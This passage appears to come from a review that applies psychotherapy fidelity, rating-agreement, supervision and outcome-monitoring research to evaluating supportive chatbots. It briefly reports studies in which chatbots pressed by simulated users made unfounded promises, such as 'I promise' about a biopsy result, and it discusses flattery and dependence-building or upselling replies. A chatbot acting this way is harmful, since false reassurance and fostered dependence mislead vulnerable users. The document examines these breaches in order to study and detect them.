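The simulated users in both studies pushed much harder than most people would, but that doesn't excuse the breaches. Psychiatric Times notes that clients start most boundary transgressions in therapy and that the therapist remains responsible for refusing. Tests with pushy simulated users can show that a model is capable of a breach and which of several models commits one sooner under the same treatment, but not how often breaches happen in ordinary use.

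Pressure and length also increase together in these tests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show on their own that longer conversations cause worse conduct. A control group of simulated users who kept talking for 15 turns without escalating would help separate the effects of pressure and length.

Stopping at the first breach makes sense for measuring time-to-breach, but it prevents any test of the slippery slope. A chatbot that says "I promise" in turn 9 might go on to claim to be the user's only friend, or it might return to sober answers as soon as she asks about her appointment. Psychiatrists looked back from cases that had already ended in serious violations, and these chatbot studies stop at the first breach, so neither kind of evidence shows how often a first breach leads to a serious violation.

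Weilnhammer and colleagues come closest to filling the gap with an experiment that replaced a bad reply with a safer one. The replacement had a small effect over the next five turns. A fuller test would let conversations continue after a breach, give half of them a corrected reply, and keep the user's later messages the same in both groups. It would record both the number and the kind of breaches, because a second false promise is different from a move toward dependence.

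### Three hard cases

Some replies would pass or fail depending on who judged them. "I'm here for you" is ordinary warmth when a therapist says it in a session, and usually when a general assistant writes it. Cheng and colleagues looked for explicit commitments, so the sentence alone should pass by their criteria. But if a user has just written that she no longer needs her friends because she has the chatbot, "I'm here for you" may sound like agreement. The reply would then at least come close to a crossing, and it would be a violation if she stopped seeing her friends because of it.

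A therapist who answers the phone at two in the morning departs from her usual hours, and Gutheil and Gabbard report that clinicians disagree about calls between sessions. Some consider them necessary for clients with borderline personality disorder, who may panic when the therapist seems to have disappeared. Others think they make treatment worse and allow them only in emergencies. A general chatbot answers at any hour, so a reply at night is neither a crossing nor a violation. An unprompted message at two in the morning would be a crossing for most products, and a violation if it kept a vulnerable user awake to increase her use of the app. A treatment product with a planned end to each session would also cross a boundary by continuing past it, though this might be right in a crisis.

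Whether a chatbot crosses a boundary by mentioning a user's birthday depends on what the user expects. A therapist who mentions a client's birthday, like the one who sent flowers, does something small and usually kind. A companion product that does so is fulfilling its role, and so is a general assistant that uses a date the user asked it to remember. But if a user mentioned the date once, months ago, and didn't know the system had stored it, the greeting may feel intrusive. She can ask how the chatbot knew, and its maker can let her delete the note, which gives her some of the protection that a therapist offers by discussing a crossing. If the greeting came with an offer to celebrate by upgrading her subscription, and she was alone that day, it would be much closer to exploitation, even if every sentence were friendly.

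## Treatment fidelity: how it is rated and whether it predicts outcomes

Two sensible people could disagree about the birthday greeting, and a rating is of little use if it depends on who gives it. Psychotherapy researchers have spent decades on this problem, defining treatment fidelity precisely, writing long rating manuals and training raters until they mostly agree. They have had less success showing that clients recover better when fidelity ratings are high.

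### What fidelity covers

Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, divide treatment fidelity, which they call integrity, into three parts:

- adherence, or how far the therapist uses the methods that the treatment prescribes and avoids the ones it proscribes
- competence, or how skilfully and appropriately the therapist uses those methods
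- differentiation, or whether a listener could tell the treatment apart from other treatments.

A therapist who asks a man with panic disorder to run up the stairs is adhering to exposure therapy. If she has him start before he has said what he expects to happen, she is doing it with little competence. If she then spends half an hour interpreting his dreams, a listener might not be able to tell which treatment he is getting. A rater can't judge how well she used a method she never used, so a competence rating requires some adherence.

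Some adherence forms list only what the therapist should do. Power and colleagues point out that a form must also list the proscribed methods to measure differentiation. Leaving them out would matter even more with a chatbot. If a form listed only behaviors such as restating the woman's worry and asking about the wait, the invented conversation could score well and the words "I promise" would go unrecorded.

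Adherence, competence and differentiation all concern what the therapist does. *Fidelity considerations in translational research* describes a wider scheme, proposed in 2004 by a group at the US National Institutes of Health. It has five parts: the treatment's design, the training of the people who give it, its delivery, its receipt and its enactment. According to *A protocol for monitoring fidelity of a preconception-life course intervention*, receipt concerns whether clients understand the treatment and can use its skills during a session. Enactment concerns whether they use those skills in their own lives.

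A later model by Gearing and colleagues leaves out enactment, because a client may be unwilling or unable to apply what a perfectly faithful therapist has taught. That is fair to the therapist, but enactment includes whether the woman goes to her follow-up appointment, which is probably the most important thing to find out about her conversation. The transcript wouldn't show it, and researchers seldom measure enactment. *Assessment of fidelity in individual level behaviour change interventions promoting physical activity*, a review, found 66 ways of measuring fidelity, of which 52 concerned delivery, eight enactment and four receipt.

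### From recording to score

The standard way to rate delivery has six steps.

1. Researchers record the sessions and draw a random sample from the early, middle and late phases of treatment.
2. They write a manual that defines each prescribed and proscribed act, with examples and rules for doubtful cases.
3. They train raters who have no part in the treatment, using practice recordings, until the raters' scores agree well enough.
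4. Two raters score the same session separately, for at least some of the sessions.
5. The researchers calculate how closely the two sets of scores agree.
6. The raters keep meeting to score recordings together, and retrain if their standards have shifted.

Agreement between raters on numerical scores is usually measured with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when their scores are identical and close to 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. In *Therapist self-report reliability and accuracy in individual vs. conjoint systemic family therapy sessions* (Marino, Porter and colleagues, 2026), inexperienced raters met twice a week for two months and began the real scoring only after reaching an ICC of 0.65 on 80% of the items. Two raters then scored every session, and their total scores agreed very well, with an ICC of 0.88.

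Most projects limit their fidelity rating in some way. In a trial of therapy for delusions, *Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions (CBTd-E)*, five raters had ten hours of training and scored one session in five, but a second rater checked only 13 recordings. Patients could also join the trial without agreeing to be recorded, so the scores cover only those who agreed.

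*Treatment Fidelity in a Feasibility Trial of the Aphasia Intervention* reports that the usual advice is to review at least 10% of sessions, and ideally 20%. A 20% sample can estimate what a therapist normally does, but it is likely to miss something she does only once. If one session in a course of treatment contains a serious mistake, the sample has a 20% chance of including it. The same would be true of a company that read a fifth of its chatbot's conversations.

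The sixth step exists because raters drift too. Someone who has listened to weak sessions for a month may start to give average ones high marks. Comparing two raters won't necessarily reveal this, since both may have grown more lenient. A recording with scores set in advance gives them a fixed standard to check their ratings against. The training consultants in *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications* learned their scale from a standard set of such recordings, then met monthly to rate and discuss a session.

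### A scale for cognitive therapy

The revised Cognitive Therapy Scale measures how well a therapist delivers a session of cognitive behavioural therapy. Five of its 12 items cover general skills, and the other seven cover methods specific to the treatment, such as drawing out the client's important thoughts, setting homework, and asking questions that help the client reach a conclusion rather than supplying it (guided discovery). In *Mental healthcare in paediatric epilepsy clinics*, a therapist needed at least half of the possible marks, and at least 2 on every item, to pass. The researchers scored 251 of 2,269 sessions and had an outside expert rescore 30 of those.

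Telling a client "You're going to be fine" is nearly the opposite of guided discovery. But the rater scores the whole session, so a therapist who said it once and did everything else well might lose a point or two and still pass.

Raters find this kind of scale hard to use consistently. According to *Therapist competence, therapy quality, and therapist training*, researchers have struggled to define the items and keep them distinct, which has made agreement between raters less than satisfactory. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* reports ICCs from 0.51 to 0.74 for a German version of the scale, depending on the session. Deciding whether a therapist passes may be easier than giving an exact score. The training consultants who used an older 11-item version had an ICC of only 0.61, but they agreed on who had passed in 14 of 15 sessions.

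### A scale for motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing helps people find their own reasons to change a habit such as drinking. The *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) sets out a scale for rating it that combines overall impressions with counts. *From Persuasion to Partnership* calls this scale the most widely used standard in research and training.

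The rater first writes down the change that the conversation is supposed to promote, then listens to a random 20-minute segment. The rater gives four scores from 1 to 5, starting each at 3 and moving up or down. The scores are for encouraging the client's own talk of change, not dwelling on reasons against it, partnership, and empathy. The rater also counts particular acts, including questions, reflections and affirmations. Confronting the client ("Think of your kids, for crying out loud.") and trying to persuade the client without permission are the two acts that count against the therapist.

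Raters code the same advice differently depending on whether the therapist has permission to give it. If a therapist asks whether she may share some ways to quit smoking and the client says yes, she can recommend nicotine gum without penalty. If she tells him to try it without asking, the rater counts it as persuasion.

Under the manual, praise counts as an affirmation only if it names something specific and genuine about the client, so "You did great!" earns no credit. After two or three affirmations, further ones usually don't count. The empathy scale measures understanding of the client's point of view, not warmth. A chatbot that flattered its users would therefore get little credit for it under this manual, though a user rating the same conversation might give it the top score.

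A developer couldn't simply apply this scale to chatbots, though. It requires the client to have a behaviour to change, and the woman waiting for her biopsy result has none, except perhaps going to the follow-up appointment. Moyers and colleagues say the scale is of limited value when the clinician doesn't want to steer the client toward a particular goal.

Rating only a 20-minute segment also makes it easy to miss remarks near the end of a session. Suppose a session lasts an hour and the rater starts at a random point in the first 40 minutes. A remark made in minute 30 has an even chance of falling within the segment, but a remark made in minute 55 has only a one in eight chance. The invented chatbot made its promise in its last reply, the part of a conversation that this procedure is least likely to include. Moyers and colleagues chose short segments because coders lost concentration during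 longer ones and found it harder to form an overall judgement.

The manual's suggested thresholds for good practice, which include two reflections for every question, are based on expert opinion alone, as Moyers and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest no maximum for persuasion or confrontation. The overall scores can also be too unreliable to use. A study of a community programme for young people, *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings*, used a version of the scale with five overall scores, but kept only the behaviour counts because its raters disagreed too much on the scores.

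### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

When raters sort replies into categories, researchers often report the percentage on which the raters agreed. This figure can be badly misleading. Suppose two raters read the same ten chatbot replies and mark each one that contains an unfounded guarantee.

| | Rater B: guarantee | Rater B: no guarantee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: guarantee | 1 | 1 | 2 |
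| Rater A: no guarantee | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 2 | 8 | 10 |

They agree on eight of the ten replies, or 80%. But each of them marked only two, so they would have agreed on most replies even if they had marked them at random. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce. The formula, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives it, is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

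By chance, the raters would both mark a reply 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04) and both pass it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. By a common convention, this is "fair" agreement (0.21 to 0.40), while 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. The shoulder-fracture study *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* uses the same labels but describes them as arbitrary.

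If each rater had marked five replies and they had agreed on eight of the ten, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.60. If Rater A had marked one reply and Rater B none, they would have agreed on 90%, but kappa would be 0 because chance agreement would also be 0.9.

In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters tested a checklist for a hospital admission scheme. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was 0.027 because nearly all the ratings were the same. On five other items in that part of the checklist, everyone gave the same rating every time, so the researchers could not calculate kappa.

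Anyone monitoring a good chatbot will run into this problem, because most of its replies contain no breach. When Wang and colleagues tested their judge model, their two experts agreed on 92 of 100 conversations (kappa 0.83), but about two-thirds of the 100 contained a breach. If each expert had found breaches in only five of the conversations and they had still agreed on 92, kappa would have been about 0.16. If a company reports only percentage agreement on ordinary conversations, its users learn almost nothing about whether its raters can recognise a bad reply.

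Raters can have a high kappa and still be wrong. If two raters both think "everything will turn out all right" is harmless comfort, neither will flag it, and this will count as agreement.

### How therapists rate themselves

Asking therapists what they did would be much cheaper, but their answers may be biased. Walfish, McAlister and colleagues (2012), in *An Investigation of Self-Assessment Bias in Mental Health Providers*, asked American clinicians in private practice to compare their skills with those of colleagues who had similar credentials. The 129 who replied placed themselves at the 80th percentile on average. A quarter chose the 90th percentile or higher, and nobody chose below the 50th. They also believed 77% of their clients improved and fewer than 4% got worse. Walfish and colleagues compare this with a study of 6,000 patients in routine care, of whom about a third improved and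 8% got worse.

Most of the clinicians who replied to Walfish and colleagues thought they were well above average. That can't be true of clinicians in general, but it could be true of some who replied. Only 26% of the clinicians contacted replied, and confident or unusually good ones may have been keener to respond. Walfish and colleagues didn't know how the respondents' clients had fared.

Parker and Waller (2014), in *Factors related to psychotherapists' self-assessment when treating anxiety and other disorders*, found a milder version of this in Britain. Their 195 clinicians rated themselves 65.7 on average, on a scale where 50 meant average. Clinicians who had been qualified longer rated themselves somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.27), and the amount of supervision they received made no difference. Parker and Waller also cite a study by Brosan and colleagues in which the less competent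 therapists overrated themselves the most. Some of that is bound to happen by chance, because a therapist whose recorded session happened to go badly gets a lower competence rating, which leaves more room to overrate themselves.

Marino and colleagues compared therapists' reports of what they did in particular sessions, rather than their general opinions of their skills, with trained observers' ratings. Eighteen family therapists in New York submitted 165 recordings, made between 2007 and 2012, and rated their use of seven techniques straight after each session. Their total scores agreed well with the observers' (ICC = 0.76). Agreement was good for work on parental monitoring and family rules (0.72) but poor for the much vaguer technique of exploring a family's underlying themes, such as trust or loyalty (0.31).

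The therapists overestimated how much family therapy they had delivered when they saw a client alone, and were more accurate when relatives were in the room. Marino and colleagues had expected the reverse. Perhaps therapists who saw a client alone were remembering their intention to bring the family in rather than what they did in the session.

These results are better than those of most earlier comparisons between therapists' and observers' ratings, which were disappointing according to *Measurement training and feedback system for implementation of evidence-based treatment*. Clinics still use self-reports largely because they are quick, cheap and unobtrusive. Ratings by a colleague may be a reasonable compromise. In *Assessing fidelity to family-based treatment*, a peer's ratings of individual items were closer to an expert's than the therapists' or the clients' parents' ratings were. The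 paper suggests that giving or receiving a treatment may make it harder to judge objectively. The same caution applies to the young people in RAND's survey, 92% of whom had found a chatbot's advice helpful.

### Do clients do better when fidelity is high?

The first large review of whether fidelity predicts outcomes, *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010), found almost no relationship. It combined studies of mostly individual therapy with adults. Adherence correlated with outcome at 0.02 and competence at 0.07, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

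Power and colleagues repeated the meta-analysis with 62 studies. *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence and outcome* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) did the same with 35 studies of children and adolescents. In the table, "integrity" means a combined measure, usually of adherence and competence.

| | Correlation with outcome | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
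|---|---|---|---|
| **Adults, non-hierarchical studies (Power and colleagues)** | | | |
| Adherence | 0.06 | −0.03 to 0.16 | 37 |
| Competence | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.26 | 32 |
| Integrity | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.23 | 4 |
| **Adults, hierarchical studies (Power and colleagues)** | | | |
| Adherence | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.25 | 8 |
| Competence | 0.03 | −0.15 to 0.21 | 7 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.01 to 0.43 | 3 |
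| **Children and adolescents (Collyer and colleagues)** | | | |
| Adherence | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.13 | 29 |
| Competence | 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.07 | 9 |
| Integrity | 0.06 | −0.07 to 0.19 | 5 |

A hierarchical study accounts for several clients sharing a therapist. Suppose one therapist is warm and quick to understand people. Raters may judge her highly competent, and her clients may do well, even though her handling of the treatment's methods had little to do with it. A non-hierarchical study would count each of those clients as evidence that competence improves outcomes, while a hierarchical one can separate the effect of having that therapist from the effect of what she did.

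The correlation for competence disappears in the hierarchical studies, which may mean it was never due to the treatment's methods. But there are only seven samples, and their confidence interval extends to 0.21, so the correlation could still be 0.17, as in the larger group. Even a correlation of 0.17 would account for only about 3% of the variance in clients' outcomes.

The results for integrity are weaker than they look. Power and colleagues treat them as new evidence that delivering specific methods skilfully matters, and they may be right. But adherence and competence each had almost no association with outcome in the hierarchical studies, so it would be odd for a combination of the two to have a fairly clear one. Differentiation might explain the gap, but they found that some studies of "integrity" never measured it, while others rated adherence and competence together without calling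 the result integrity. With three samples and an interval that starts at 0.01, chance is at least as good an explanation.

In child therapy, by contrast, the correlation with outcome is statistically significant for adherence but not for competence. Even so, adherence accounts for less than 1% of the differences in outcome. Collyer and colleagues calculated that the adherence correlation would fall to 0.07 if journals had been moderately reluctant to publish null results, and would become negative if they had been severely reluctant.

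### Why the correlations are so small

Webb and colleagues considered the simplest explanation, that techniques have little effect on whether clients improve. Many psychologists believe that clients improve because of what all decent therapies share, especially the relationship with the therapist. But that relationship's correlations with outcome are not large either. Competence also seems to matter more in some treatments than in others. Power and colleagues found that the association between competence and outcome was strongest in studies of anxiety and of cognitive therapy, and negative in studies of addiction. *Teacher Competence in Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy for Depression* reports that competence correlated with outcome at 0.28 in five studies of depression that Webb and colleagues analysed separately. It also cites a larger study by Branson and colleagues, with 43 therapists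 and 1,247 patients, that found no such association.

The studies may also contain too few bad therapists. Clinical trials select, train and supervise their therapists, often to keep fidelity high. In a trial of treatment for anxious young people, *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, every therapist's average was above the minimum for adequate adherence and competence. Such a trial can compare good delivery with very good delivery, but it can't show what happens when a therapist doesn't deliver the treatment. Branson and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Outcomes didn't rise steadily with competence, but *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* notes that the most competent tenth of therapists had the best outcomes and the least competent tenth had the worst.

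Unreliable ratings shrink a correlation as well, by an amount that one can estimate:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the outcome measure)

If the fidelity ratings have a reliability of 0.6 and the outcome measure 0.8, a true correlation of 0.25 will appear as 0.17. Correcting for this unreliability would be worthwhile for competence but would change little for adherence, whose correlation would rise only from 0.06 to about 0.09, so measurement error alone doesn't explain why the adherence correlation is small.

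Moderate adherence may also work better than very low or very high adherence. A therapist who skips half the treatment leaves out things that help, but a therapist may also lose a client by following the manual while the client is in tears about something else. Suppose clients improve by 5 points when adherence is 20% or 100%, and by 10 points when it is 60%. The linear correlation between adherence and improvement is then zero, even though adherence strongly affects improvement. Collyer and colleagues cite a study by Barber and colleagues that found such a curve, and a review by Durlak and DuPre in which results stopped improving noticeably once delivery reached about 60 to 80% of what the programme intended. They also cite work by Huppert and colleagues in which higher adherence went with worse outcomes among clients with little motivation but made no difference among motivated clients.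 Few studies have looked for such patterns, and Collyer and colleagues had too few to test for a curve.

Clients also affect how closely therapists follow the manual. A good therapist might spend more time on exposure with a client who isn't improving, much as a doctor gives more of a drug to a sicker patient. High adherence would then go with slow progress even if exposure worked. Conversely, an eager client who does all the homework makes a therapist look faithful to the manual, and probably would have recovered with a worse therapist.

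The second possibility is more troublesome because of how Power and colleagues chose their ratings. If a study had rated therapists several times, they used the rating closest to the end of treatment. By then some clients had already improved, and a client who is feeling better is easier to treat well. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* notes that researchers have recommended rating therapists in role-plays, with an actor who presents the same problem to everyone. This would remove differences between clients, but it wouldn't show how therapists respond to their own clients.

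All of these explanations could be partly true. The shortage of poorly rated therapists has the most direct support, since it is visible in the ratings. But it doesn't show how much worse clients would do with a therapist who departed further from the treatment. To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign clients to faithful and unfaithful versions of it.

### Flexibility within fidelity

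Psychologists use the phrase "flexibility within fidelity" for keeping the parts of a treatment that make it work while fitting the rest to the client. If the man with panic disorder has a bad knee, his therapist can have him ride an exercise bike instead of climbing stairs. His heart still races, and he still learns that he doesn't collapse. Researchers call this a fidelity-consistent modification. Teaching him to slow his breathing until the feeling passes would be fidelity-inconsistent, because it would keep him from learning this. Both changes depart from the manual's instructions to use stairs, so a rater needs to know the purpose of the exercise to tell which change is acceptable.

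Nobody knows for certain which parts of most treatments are essential. Collyer and colleagues describe a study by Shechtman and Leichtentritt of group counselling for children and adolescents. Encouraging the young people was associated with less anxiety, but challenging them, which was also part of the method, was associated with more aggression. A therapist who left out the challenges would have scored lower on adherence, but her clients might have done better.

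A rating form can allow for some flexibility in advance. The rule about permission in motivational interviewing, for example, lets a therapist give almost any advice as long as the client remains free to ignore it. A form for a supportive chatbot could similarly leave tone, length, humour and religious language to the user's taste, while requiring that the chatbot make no claim about a test result it hasn't seen and not discourage the user from talking to other people. The sixth reply in the invented conversation, which gave the general odds and referred the woman to her doctor, would pass however warm its tone, but the twelfth would remain doubtful.

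### Checking for harm when the benefit is uncertain

Checking whether a chatbot stays in its role may still be useful even if adherence has almost no association with recovery. The correlations mostly reflect how much of a treatment's prescribed methods therapists used, and a rare, harmful act would barely change them. Suppose that one client in a hundred receives a false promise and ends up a full standard deviation worse off, which would be a large effect. Across all clients, the correlation between receiving a false promise and outcome would be only about −0.10. The samples that Power and colleagues reviewed averaged 90 patients, so a typical study would have included roughly one such client, too few to detect the harm.

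A developer can therefore have good reason to check a chatbot for false promises even if staying in role doesn't improve users' moods.

A high fidelity score is still not evidence of benefit. The voice assistant ARC mostly followed its session plans, but its study didn't test whether the programme made older adults feel better. Power and colleagues overstate their results when they say the findings support routine monitoring of therapists, because a correlation between competence and outcome doesn't show that monitoring raises competence, or that clients benefit when it does.

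Checking can also do harm, since raters who penalise every comforting sentence could make a chatbot as distant as Kroll's trainee analyst. Anyone proposing a check for false promises should therefore have to show that it reduces them and that the chatbot can still comfort someone.

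## Supervision and outcome feedback

A fidelity score has no effect until somebody acts on it. In psychotherapy, this happens mostly through supervision, in which another clinician regularly reviews the therapist's work. Outcome monitoring instead tracks the client's symptoms and warns the therapist when progress is slow. Controlled trials of both are the closest researchers have come to testing whether correcting a therapist helps the client.

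### What reaches the supervisor

The word "supervision" covers several practices that give the supervisor very different information. Suppose the therapist treating the man with panic disorder has put off the stairs for a third week.

If a therapist describes a session from memory, she might say that her client arrived upset about his brother, so the exercise had to wait. This sounds sensible, but her supervisor can't know that she brought up the brother herself, just after the client said he was ready to try. She may be hiding this, or she may have forgotten it or never noticed. Supervision has traditionally relied on exchanging impressions in this way, according to *The Use of Routine Outcome Monitoring in Clinical Supervision* (Teti, Lo Coco and colleagues, 2026).

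It is hard to measure how much therapists leave out in supervision, because supervisors can't count omissions they don't know about. *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Park and colleagues in which therapists with a better working relationship with their supervisor disclosed more. Trust may make therapists more open, or therapists with less to hide may find supervisors easier to get on with. The correlation doesn't show how often therapists conceal something that matters to a client.

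A recording would let the supervisor hear who changed the subject. But the therapist chooses which sessions to hand over, and she may well pick the good ones. The supervisor also hears the recording only after the session is over.

In live observation, the supervisor watches the session as it happens. In one version, called bug-in-the-eye, the supervisor writes advice that appears on a screen only the therapist can see. The supervisor could write "he said he's ready", and the man might still get to the stairs that afternoon. Live observation doesn't show how the therapist works when nobody is watching.

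Consultation after training usually lasts a few months and helps therapists use a newly learned treatment with their own clients. The consultant may hear recordings or depend entirely on the therapist's account. Either way, the consultant won't find out about habits that start after consultation ends.

### Effects on therapists and on clients

Schreyer and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of supervision, including consultation, and combined 13 of them in meta-analyses. The figures below are differences measured in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A positive figure means the supervision being tested did better.

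| | All comparisons | Against no supervision | Against another form of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's competence | 0.47 (−0.14 to 1.07) | 0.95 (0.14 to 1.76) | 0.12 (−0.54 to 0.78) |
| Relationship with the client | 0.52 (−0.24 to 1.27) | 1.12 (0.21 to 2.03) | 0.05 (−0.76 to 0.85) |
| Client's symptoms | 0.24 (0.00 to 0.48) | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |

Supervised therapists were considerably more competent than unsupervised ones, although that estimate is based on three comparisons. The effect on clients' symptoms was small and just missed statistical significance. Schreyer and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for all three outcomes. Only three of the 32 studies had a low risk of bias.

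Even if supervision works, we would expect its effect on symptoms to be small. Power and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 between competence and outcome in their larger group of studies. If competence caused the better outcomes, raising it by 0.95 standard deviations would improve clients' outcomes by 0.95 × 0.17, or about 0.16 standard deviations. A trial would need roughly 600 clients in each group to have a good chance of detecting that, and more to account for clients who share a therapist. The studies that reported their client numbers had 2,282 clients in total.

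Andersson and colleagues may also have missed a benefit of supervision because of their trial's design. They randomly chose which clients a therapist would discuss in supervision, so the therapist could apply what she learned about one client to those she didn't discuss.

Researchers have also looked for an effect by testing whether clients' outcomes differ depending on who supervises their therapist. Rousmaniere and colleagues analysed the records of 6,562 clients, 175 therapists and 23 supervisors. Teti and colleagues report that differences between supervisors explained 0% of the variance in those clients' outcomes. In *Supervisor Variance in Psychotherapy Outcome in Routine Practice*, Whipple and colleagues repeated the analysis with 3,030 clients and 39 supervisors at a university counselling centre, and found that supervisors explained less than 1% of the variance.

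The studies compared supervisors with one another, not with having no supervisor, so they don't show whether supervision helps clients. The variance between supervisors would be zero if every supervisor raised clients' improvement by three points, and also if every supervisor had no effect. The finding is evidence against the idea that a few gifted supervisors produce much better results than the rest.

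### Training with and without follow-up

*A Randomized Trial of Methods to Help Clinicians Learn Motivational Interviewing*, by Miller, Yahne and colleagues, tested what follow-up adds to a workshop. The trial randomly assigned 140 addiction clinicians to five groups. The self-study group received only a manual and training videotapes, then waited for a later workshop. The other four groups attended a two-day workshop straight away. Afterwards, one group received written feedback on recorded sessions, one had up to six half-hour coaching calls, one had both and one had neither.

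Raters scored the recordings and gave an overall rating, from 1 to 7, of how well the clinician grasped the spirit of the method. The researchers took 5 as the standard for a clinical trial.

| | Before | Day after workshop | Four months later | Recordings at four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-study | 3.65 | – | 4.13 | 23 of 23 |
| Workshop only | 3.29 | 4.57 | 4.14 | 14 of 24 |
| Workshop and feedback | 3.82 | 5.00 | 5.13 | 23 of 33 |
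| Workshop and coaching | 3.79 | 4.76 | 5.04 | 28 of 34 |
| Workshop, feedback and coaching | 3.65 | 5.04 | 5.44 | 18 of 26 |

Clinicians who had only the workshop lost some of their gains, while those with any follow-up kept theirs, but the evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks. When Miller and colleagues tested all six skill measures together, the four workshop groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.735). They write that clinicians who had only the workshop returned to baseline, but the average in their table was still 0.85 points above it. The clinicians also chose which session to submit and knew that raters would score it, so the ratings show what they could do at their best.

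Coaching alone worked about as well as feedback alone. This is a little surprising, because the coaches in the coaching-only group didn't discuss scores from the recordings and relied on what clinicians told them. But every call included a role-play, which let the coach hear the clinician at work and gave the clinician some practice.

The evidence about clients is weaker. In motivational interviewing, clients who talk more about changing and resist less tend to do better later. At four months, clients' talk had improved significantly from baseline only where clinicians had received both feedback and coaching. The trial had just 18 recordings from that group and did not test it directly against the others, so this result does not establish that the combination works better than either part alone. The trial also did not measure whether clients drank less or used fewer drugs.

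Training sharply reduced responses that don't belong in the method, such as confronting the client, but it did not make clinicians use the recommended responses more often. That reduction matters for chatbots as well. In an earlier pilot, by contrast, 22 probation counsellors added some recommended responses but kept their old habits. They also left the workshop believing they had mastered the method. The researchers offered them up to six free consultations at their workplace, but the median number attended was zero.

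Skills also faded after workshops in other studies. In *A Randomized Trial Investigating Training in Motivational Interviewing for Behavioral Health Providers*, 129 Air Force clinicians had lost some of their gains by four months. The 22 clinicians in *An evaluation of workshop training in motivational interviewing* (2004) had lost some of theirs by two months, but were still better than before the workshop. For treatments of depression, *Increasing the Availability of Psychological Treatments* cites rates of competence from 21% after a workshop to 96% after long consultation with an expert who reviewed sessions and gave feedback. However, therapists who complete a long consultation may be keener or more able than those who attend a workshop.

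In a German trial by Weck and colleagues, summarised in *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence*, trainees gave people with major depression 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy and saw a supervisor every fourth session. Independent raters scored the trainees' competence, and the trial compared trainees who received those scores and brief suggestions for improvement with trainees who did not. The trainees who received the feedback became more competent, but their clients' depression and their relationships with clients did not improve more than in the other group.

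This is close to the process proposed for chatbots, in which someone rates a conversation, reports the fault and expects later conversations to improve. In the trial, it improved the trainees' conduct but had no detectable benefit for clients. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, and improving general competence is different from preventing a rare, harmful promise.

### How outcome monitoring works

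About 5 to 10% of participants in clinical trials end treatment worse than they began, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Measurement Feedback Systems* (Rognstad, Wentzel-Larsen and colleagues, 2022). Therapists seldom predict this. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Hannan and colleagues in which 40 of 550 clients deteriorated, though clinicians had predicted that only three would.

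Outcome monitoring replaces that guess with a routine.

1. Before each session, the client fills in a short questionnaire. The PHQ-9, for example, asks about nine symptoms of depression and gives a total from 0 to 27, where higher is worse.
2. Software plots the score against an expected recovery curve, calculated from earlier clients who started with similar symptoms.
3. If the score is worse than the expected range, an alert appears on the therapist's screen.
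4. The therapist asks the client what might be getting in the way, and takes the case to supervision.
5. They change something, then watch the next few scores to see whether it helped.

Suppose a client starts with a score of 18, and most people who start there score between 6 and 16 by the fourth session. If she scores 17, she has improved slightly, but the alert still appears because similar clients have usually improved more. An early alert is useful because, as *Trajectories of depression and anxiety symptom change during psychological therapy* notes, improvement is typically fastest between the second and fourth sessions and then levels off.

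### Who benefited in the English trial

In *Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety*, Delgadillo, de Jong and colleagues (2018) tested such a system in eight National Health Service organisations. They randomly assigned 77 therapists, who treated 2,233 clients, to provide either feedback-informed or usual treatment. All the therapists could see charts of their clients' scores and had regular supervision. The 39 in the feedback group also saw the expected curves and red alerts, and had 6.5 hours of training in how to respond to them.

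Across all clients, feedback made no significant difference to symptoms at the end of treatment. It did help clients who were "not on track", meaning their scores had at some point gone above the expected range.

| Clients not on track | Feedback | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 678 of 1,176 | 610 of 1,057 |
| Ended reliably worse | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Ended reliably better | 60.8% | 52.0% |
| Average PHQ-9 before treatment | 14.47 | 15.45 |
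| Average PHQ-9 after treatment | 10.89 | 12.53 |

The difference in deterioration was statistically significant and amounted to about one fewer client getting worse for every 22 who were not on track. The difference in improvement was not significant once the analysis adjusted for how ill clients were at the start and which therapist they saw.

Delgadillo and colleagues report an effect of 0.23 standard deviations on depression in this group. That figure is the gap between the two average scores after treatment, but the feedback clients had started about one point lower. The coefficients in the paper's adjusted model still imply a benefit, but of roughly 0.8 points on the 27-point scale, about half the raw gap.

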